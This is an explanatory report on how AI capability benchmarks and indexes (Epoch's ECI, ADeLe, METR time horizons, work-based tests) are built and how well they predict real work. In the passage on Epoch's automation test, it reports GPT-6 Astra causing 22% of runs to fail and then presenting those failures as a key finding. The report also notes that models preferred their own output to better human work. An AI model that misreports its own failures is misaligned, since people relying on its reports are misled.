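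Burnell and colleagues' main complaint is that earlier tests of progress towards AGI lack "robust comparisons to human performance". Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5's 57% is not a human percentile, nor does it represent 57% of an adult's ability. The sample tasks include an integral and a difficult algebra problem, so many educated adults would score below 100%, but we would have to test them to know how far below.

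### The quality of human baselines

LinkedIn tells people who play its puzzle games that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Bean, Hafner and colleagues use this as an example of a poor measure in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, since racing someone at sudoku is an unreliable way to tell who is smarter. The comparison group is also unclear, because the chief executives who play may differ from those who don't.

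Many AI benchmarks provide even less information. *Measuring what Matters* found a comparison with human performance in only about a third of the benchmarks it reviewed. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one gave a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. A person who had ten seconds per image on a phone might score far lower than one who could zoom in for five minutes.

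*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the conditions they worked under. Developers without a baseline must explain why. Reports should also state how participants were paid, because people who earn the same for a careless answer have less reason to try.

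Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. They would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report the percentage that the model outperforms. This sample suits claims about people in general, but a claim about lawyers requires a sample of lawyers. Identical conditions can be unfair, because a prompt that suits a model may confuse a person, and a ban on notes hurts people more than a model that can reread everything it has written.

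The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of people. Suppose three people each get 80% of the questions right, and their errors are independent. Their average is 80%, a majority vote among them gets 90%, and at least one of them is right on 99% of the questions. A model that scores 85% is above "human level" by the first measure and below it by the other two. ARC Prize's human score of 100% on its games used the third measure, though the average tester did much worse.

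Testing only a few people adds further uncertainty. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five people has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a model that scores five points above their average may not be better than people in general. With 100 people, the standard error is 1.5 points.

### What "above human level" must specify

Anyone who says that a model is above human level should state at least:

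- which people it was compared with, how many there were, and how the testers recruited and paid them
- whether the human figure is an average, a percentile, the best individual or a group's combined answer, with its margin of error
- whether the people and the model answered the same items, and who graded them
- how much time, how many attempts and which tools each side had, including the model's prompt and harness
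- whether the claim covers only those items or a wider ability, and if it is wider, what evidence shows that the score predicts that ability in models.

For example, a tester might report that a model answered 82% of 200 contract-law questions correctly in one attempt without web search. The report might add that 60 practising lawyers averaged 74% on the same questions, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and that they were paid for each correct answer and had four hours and no reference books. A reader could then conclude that the model beat the average lawyer on those questions under those conditions, but that the lawyers might have done better with their books.

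## Reporting one score or a profile of abilities

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks were designed to measure different things. Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, gives the example of Gemini 3, which Google launched with a table showing it ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. If all scores rise and fall together, evaluators can report one number for each model and lose little information. Otherwise, a single number may hide a weakness that matters to the people who rely on it.

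### Summarizing many tests with a few factors

Suppose an evaluator gives four tests to a large number of models and works out the correlation between each pair of scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These figures are invented:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
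| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summaries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dialogue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models. In this table, that sum is the total of the four scores, once they are on a common scale, and it captures (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 70% of the variation. The next component, which must be uncorrelated with the total, is the sum of the two mathematics scores minus the sum of the two language scores. It captures (1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 20%. The other 10% consists of differences between algebra and geometry and between summaries and dialogue.

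Factor analysis starts from the assumption that hidden abilities cause the scores. With one ability,

score on a test = loading × ability + a part specific to that test

and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four loadings of 0.77 would make every correlation about 0.6. The table has 0.8 for some pairs and 0.5 for others, so an analyst might add a second factor.

The analyst also has to decide how many components to keep. A common rule is to keep a component only if it accounts for more of the variation than the average test does, which is 25% here. Under that rule, the analyst would keep only the total. An analyst who wanted to account for 90% of the variation would keep two components. Either would be a reasonable description of the table.

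### One factor, two or three

Studies disagree about how many factors underlie language models' abilities. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two such studies. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, while Ryan Burnell and co-authors found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Burnham analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and found one large component and a small, doubtful one. The large component captured about half of the variation in scores. Its weights were fairly even, and all the sizable ones were positive. He estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made this component look stronger than it is, because an estimated score can't show that a model is unusual.

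The small component was only slightly larger than one would expect in random data. It gave positive weights to tests where a model operates a computer or does office work as an agent, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham first read it as skill at agent tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics, but a colleague looked at the list and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

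The number of factors an analyst finds depends partly on which models are included. Suppose each of two test scores depends partly on the model's size and partly on a skill needed only for that test, and that the two skills are unrelated. In a sample of models from tiny to huge, the part of each score due to size might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the part due to skill 10. The correlation between the tests is then 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. Among the leading models, the standard deviation due to size might be only 5 points, with the one due to skill still 10, and the correlation falls to 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. An analyst would find a strong general factor in the wide sample and hardly any in the narrow one, even though the tests and skills are the same.

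The ADeLe Team, who favour defining abilities in advance, add that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have or all lack. If every model in a sample writes grammatical English, no grammar factor will appear. The choice of tests also matters, and the team point out that Burnham's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.

They also think it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and to call them "jagged", or unevenly skilled. But a component that captures half of the variation leaves the other half for unevenness. This kind of analysis looks for variation that benchmarks share, so a strength that shows up on only one will look like noise.

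### Why the scores rise together

Burnham describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

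There are past examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained to predict text, outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks. Burnham takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though that training might also carry over to other tasks.

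In a deep world, a general score should predict performance on a task that no developer has thought about, whereas in a contingent world it predicts performance only on the kinds of task that developers are working on. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that isn't in the training data and checking whether its scores follow the general component. However, nobody outside the companies knows which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention, which could distort the results.

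Size is another possible explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Psychologists who apply factor analysis to people have no comparable variable to worry about. Kearns compares three statistical models:

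- A latent factor model explains scores by hidden capabilities and measurement error, but ignores size.
- An observational scaling law extracts capabilities from the scores with principal component analysis and relates them to the scale of training, but ignores measurement error.
- The structured capabilities model, which is Kearns's own, lets size influence the capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, with some error in each score.

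Kearns compared a structured model with latent factor models and a scaling law, using scores from a public ranking, the OpenLLM Leaderboard, on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection from BIG-bench. The structured model fitted the data better than the latent factor models by measures that penalize needless complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling law did. Those subtasks came from the same collection, so we don't know how well it would predict scores on a very different kind of test.

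The common factor can be real even if it is linked to model size. Children's vocabulary and arithmetic scores both rise with age, and older children do know more words and more arithmetic. Someone who wants to know whether the two tests measure the same ability should still compare children of the same age. Likewise, an analyst studying what benchmarks measure needs to allow for model size, but a buyer wants the more capable model whatever its size. The link also doesn't decide between the deep and contingent worlds, because the developers with the largest models can usually also afford the most specialized data. Analysts can't apply the structured model to most commercial systems, because their developers keep the number of parameters secret.

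### Putting models and tests on one scale

Averages aren't comparable when models have taken different tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, solves this problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

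expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The benchmarks WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty in the index (D = 145.4), but WeirdML has a slope (α) of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability (C) of 150, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.

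| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

(The last two rows apply the formula to scores from November 2026.)

ARC-AGI separates models well when their capability is close to its difficulty. It is almost useless for comparing Astra with Fable 5.2, because both should get nearly everything right. Their WeirdML scores still differ by four points.

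*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which relies on overlap between tests. If an old model and a middling one both took benchmark X, and the middling one and a new one both took benchmark Y, Epoch can compare the old model with the new one even though they have no test in common. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

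The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 means that it leads GPT-5 by slightly more than GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

### How firm an index value is

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, up from Astra's previous high of 169. Epoch had just switched to a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for each model. It can now estimate, for instance, that Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This probability assumes that one general capability exists and that the 41 benchmarks measure it.

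The choice of tests can change which model leads. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch gives separate scores by subject. Astra then scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index with more software tests could have put Fable 5.1 first. This split also resembles the Claude component that Burnham found in older models, which suggests that the component was more than noise.

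According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Epoch rescales each subject's scores to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics or in software. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to score that subject separately.

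Refitting can also change a score. When Epoch AI adds data, scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results, according to its FAQ. Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so new test results may account for most of the rise. A lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

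Epoch's choice of how to record perfect scores also affects its ECI, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The probability distribution that Epoch now uses for scores can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9%. At ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. Other results pull the estimate back towards a plausible value, but the choice matters more as models reach the maximum score on more benchmarks.

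Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index by choosing the weights itself. Artificial Analysis divides version 5.0.1 into four equal categories:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
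| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index depends on programming more than its labels suggest. Models work through a command line in both Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, so the three tests of writing code or working at a command line make up 40% of the total. This emphasis makes sense for a company that wants software agents, but a school choosing an AI tutor would want a different index.

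How raw results are converted into percentages also affects how much a test counts, beyond its stated weight. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase with an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 200 Elo points raises the test's score by 10 percentage points. Because the test has a 15% weight, the index rises by 1.5 points. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add three points.

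In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release second on the index and gave the small open model Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20. OpenAI's launch page listed a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Such scores are comparable only within one version of the index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* describes an earlier revision that replaced three worn-out tests and kept seven, including GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam. Version 5.0.1 includes none of those seven in the same form. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, for comparisons over several years.

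### Separating two abilities in one test

Item response theory can also estimate several abilities at once. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human baselines* extends Epoch's method to four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, scores models on two abilities using their answers to individual questions. Ai2 fitted it to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten from a set of safety tests. Ai2 did not label the benchmarks by type, but every time it ran the analysis, the result was two dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning.

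With two abilities, the chance of the right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁ × safety + a₂ × reasoning − b)))

where a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each ability and b is its difficulty. Suppose a question in a safety test has a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 1.5 and b = 0. A cautious but weak model, with 2 for safety and −1 for reasoning, has a 25% chance of getting it right. A reckless but strong model, with −1 for safety and 2 for reasoning, has a 94% chance. A benchmark full of such questions would make the reckless model look safer.

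Ai2 found that scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, correlated much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. One question involves a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype becomes relevant. A low BBQ score may therefore partly reflect poor reading rather than prejudice.

WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, showed the opposite pattern. Models with stronger reasoning scored lower, because the test treats failing to supply the knowledge as correct. A model can therefore do well through ignorance. Other benchmarks mixed different kinds of question. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones, which check whether a model refuses too often, correlated with reasoning. In HarmBench, scores on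 requests for copyrighted song lyrics correlated much less with safety than scores on requests for phishing emails did.

These results are a good reason to report the parts of a safety benchmark separately, but they don't show that models have only two abilities. Ai2 included tests of safety and reasoning and found those two dimensions. A collection with coding or vision tests might well have produced others.

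### Describing items by what they demand

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") doesn't need a group of models for comparison. Zhou and colleagues (2025) described it first in a preprint and then in *Nature*. They define 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. A false-belief story, for example, might be rated 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

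To measure a model's abilities, they proceed in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every item on all 18 scales, using a written guide with three examples for each level. The collection has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
2. The model answers the items.
3. For each scale, the researchers select the items on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level.
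4. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

The 15 models measured this way ranged from the tiny Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the 3,785 selected items right. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike accuracy, this measure of ability largely doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items.

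Zhou and colleagues use a simplified example with four abilities to show how a profile explains a failure. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because the item demands 4 in the second ability, where the model has only 2. Comparing only the averages, 2.25 for the model and 1.25 for the item, would suggest that the model should succeed, because the model's strength in the third ability raises its average but doesn't help it meet the demand for the second.

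The scales also help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Tests labelled "reasoning" range from basic problems to ones that combine advanced logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by a project partner, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons well or hardly at all. Zhou and colleagues answer that models can reason up to a certain level, which differs from model to model.

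Many benchmarks in the collection required abilities that their names don't mention. A logic test from a civil service exam also required considerable competence in almost every other ability. Three tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish good models from very good ones. The ADeLe Team later rated 14 benchmarks on how well the abilities they measure match the ones their designers claimed. The best, SciBench, got 40%, and nine got zero. The standard is strict, since it apparently counts every extra ability against a test, and a test rated zero may still be useful for prediction. But without other evidence, a model's score on such a test shouldn't be reported as a measure of the claimed ability.

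### How well the profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the item labels and a model's past results to predict whether that model would solve a new item. They measured the program's predictions with AUROC. This is how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

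On new items from tasks it had already seen, the program scored 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 405B. On unseen tasks, it scored 0.85 and 0.84. Microsoft's summary gives "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for these two models. That appears to be the 0.88 score, which is for tasks the program had already seen and doesn't mean that 88% of its predictions were right.

Across all 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones, AUROC averaged 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the items' text did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unseen ones, at 0.79. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics card for each model tested, while the simple program took four seconds once the labels existed. The labels therefore carry information that transfers to new tasks, although the program is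 less reliable on unseen benchmarks.

*Scales++*, by another team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), used 16 of the scales to pick small, varied samples of items. With 0.25% of the items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the team predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2% sample gave an average error of 2.9 points, which is less impressive because many models at the time scored under 10%.

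None of this shows that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted performance almost as well as all of them, and some scales overlap heavily. Abstraction, for instance, correlated above 0.8 with two others. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities is not very important as long as researchers check which ones predict performance. A reader can use the profile to see where a model fails without assuming that it describes the model's inner workings.

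GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the consensus of five people, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.94. But GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict, so its labels may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. The effect is probably small, since Llama 3.1 405B's results were almost as easy to predict.

A bigger limitation is that the strongest model tested, o1, was far behind the leading models of late 2026. Even among these models, the best often solved items at level 5. Testers will need many harder items to measure current models, and the curves can't show how those models will do at levels that no item reaches.

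The scales also rely on human categories. Zhou and colleagues drew on theories of human abilities, studies of animals and AI benchmarks, and they acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they think are not very informative about AI. Familiar names make the profiles easier to read, but a model could have an important weakness that no human category describes. Errors that the 18 demands don't explain would be a good place to look for one.

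### Choosing what to report

A single index suits questions about the field as a whole, such as whether progress has sped up or how far one group of models trails another. It can also narrow a long list of candidates. It is a poor guide for a particular job, since models with the same score can differ widely in how well they do that job. Anyone who publishes an index should give its version, tests, weights, scores by subject and margin of error.

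A profile is more useful than a single score when a job depends heavily on one or two abilities, but it is also more likely to mislead by chance, because each ability is measured with only some of the items. Zhou and colleagues had about 300 items for understanding other minds, and they advise caution with those results. If a tester reports 18 abilities, each with a 90% interval, nearly two of the intervals will miss the true value on average. A dip in a radar chart may therefore come from a few unlucky items, and a tester should check it on new ones before telling a buyer that the model has a weakness.

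## Checking whether scores predict real work

A buyer who reads that a model scores 174 on Epoch's index wants to know whether the reports it writes will need rewriting. New test items can show that the score wasn't luck, but answering the buyer's question requires comparing scores with real work.

### How to run the check

An evaluator who wants to test predictive validity should:

1. Choose an outcome outside the test, such as the share of a model's draft reports that an editor accepts unchanged, before looking at any scores.
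2. Use older models to work out how the outcome rises with the score.
3. Predict the outcome for newer models that played no part in building the test or fitting the curve, and write the predictions down.
4. Make a second set of predictions from release dates alone, and compare the errors.

The release dates matter because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any score that has risen since 2023 will correlate with any kind of work that models have improved at since 2023, whether or not the two have anything else in common. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of reports accepted:

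| New model | Predicted from score | Predicted from release date | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 35% |
| B | 48% | 46% | 52% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| D | 62% | 54% | 45% |

The average error is 8 points when predicting from the score and 8.75 when predicting from the date, so the score adds very little. The largest error is also for model D, which a buyer going by scores would have picked.

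Most of these checks include only a few models. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. ADeLe avoids this problem by predicting results on individual items, so that each item is a data point, but the items come from benchmarks rather than real work.

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, compared models' general scores with their results on routine office tasks, such as finding files and extracting sales figures from spreadsheets and databases. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time correctly identified the best and worst models, but it ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku second from the bottom, while Haiku was near the top on the office tasks. Roig's figures for 18 models on τ²-Bench Telecom, a popular test of tool use, imply a rank correlation with the office tasks of only about 0.06, though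 with so few models the true value could still be as high as 0.5. Release date was also an unreliable guide, since the older Qwen2.5 72B beat every original Qwen3 model that ran without reasoning.

These models are old and mostly small, and the chores are themselves a benchmark, built by a company that sells to businesses. The results also depended heavily on settings. Qwen3 14B answered one of 720 spreadsheet questions correctly with reasoning switched off, and 47% of them with it on. A prediction for Qwen3 14B is therefore of little use without the reasoning setting.

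### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried this check on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Staff scored the output against the points they would expect a colleague's work to meet.

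In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, because the points they met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean one.

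The results of the November round are harder to reconcile with index scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analyzing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using them to grade such tasks would have given the models higher scores.

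Hand grading is slow, but the remaining faults may require it because faults that are hard to describe are hard to check automatically. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rates Fable 5.2 as often expert and "almost" AGI, and finds that its weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

Whether a 17-point gap is meaningful depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. The October round had 11 tasks. If the gap typically varied by 20 points between tasks, its standard error would be 6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it varied by 35 points, the standard error would be 10.6 points, and the two models could be equally good. Epoch's staff also work for a single employer with one house style. They had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the finding that "no model met the standard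 on any task" partly reflects which tasks remained.

The two rounds support using the index for rough predictions but weaken the case for using it for precise ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had similar index scores (169 and 166) and tied on the work. Open-weight models (those anyone can download), which generally score lower on the index, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But in November, a buyer who assumed that models tied on the index would also tie at Epoch's work would have been wrong.

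A software firm might see the opposite order. Kan and colleagues tested the new models on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks they built with 14 specialist partners. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already ranked behind Fable 5.1 on Epoch's separate software score. That software score would have been a better guide for the firm than either overall ranking.

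### Tests built from paid work

Several organizations have tried to build benchmarks out of jobs people pay for. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and corporate law | 240, mostly design, video and audio |
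| Source | Experts wrote them | Professionals wrote them and made them hard for models | Freelancers had already done them for clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Scoring | Experts compare the output with a person's | A model checks a list of facts | Experts judge whether the output is at least as good as a person's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and in an outside version of GDPval it was well ahead of GPT-5.2, one of the leaders on the official version. The order of the models was therefore fairly stable across tests, which supports using general scores to rank them. But the scores themselves varied so much that the same model could look nearly ready to replace office workers on one test and nearly useless on another.

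GDPval gives the most support to the view that general ability carries over to office work. Experts preferred the work of its top-scoring model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to a professional's 60% of the time and judged the two equal another 14%. However, each task comes with all the information needed, except what a model can find on the web, and the requirements don't change partway through. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as scores rise, but as assistants for separate pieces of work rather than replacements for the whole job.

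The 4% score on the Remote Labor Index is a reason to doubt that a high general score means a model can do a freelancer's job, but it also understates what the models could do. Projects called for files from programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktop the models had, so they used weaker substitutes. In one setup they had to use a particular video generator that renders text poorly, and its faults appeared in their work. The first models also had only an hour for projects that took people an average of 29 hours. The organizers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so these obstacles don't explain the whole shortfall.

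All three February figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points, on a revised version of APEX-Agents. Because the benchmark changed, this score isn't exactly comparable with the earlier 30%, but a gap that large probably reflects real progress.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

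SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. A model receives a real problem from a software project and passes if its change makes the project's automated tests succeed. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training inflates scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

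Even without these faults, a change that passes may not be useful. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the passing changes for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. At that rate, a model with a pass rate of 80% would produce usable changes for about 40% of the problems. Maintainers also reject many changes by human programmers, so the fair comparison is with the rejection rate for those changes.

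FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's code change. Vellum, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1% in Anthropic's comparison the following month. Fable 5.2 also has the highest score recorded on Epoch's index, so FrontierCode supports using a general score to identify a model that programs well. However, the FrontierCode results don't support treating a near-perfect score on an older coding test as evidence of near-perfect work.

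### Judging research

General scores look least reliable as a guide to research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgement in *TASTE*, where a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one experts rated higher. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

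With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, especially as it was the best of several models' scores, and the later results needn't mean that newer models have got worse. But these newer models lead the general indexes, and they should have scored clearly above chance if research judgement rose with general ability. *TASTE* weakens the inference from general scores more than any of the job-like tests do. However, the experts' ratings are opinions about proposals rather than results, and an estimate of 77% for people suggests that the experts often disagree.

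In Epoch AI's test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models had to invent a training method that performed as well as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain. The comparison is demanding because the paper describes an idea that worked, and most researchers' ideas don't. A fairer baseline would be what a typical researcher achieves with the same budget, including failed attempts.

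### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses general ability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

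METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and b is 0.9 (an invented value):

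| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.8 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 22% |

Someone who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100 could rely on this one for ten-minute tasks but not for 27-hour tasks. The ten-minute figure is uncertain because it depends on the curve keeping its shape far from the midpoint.

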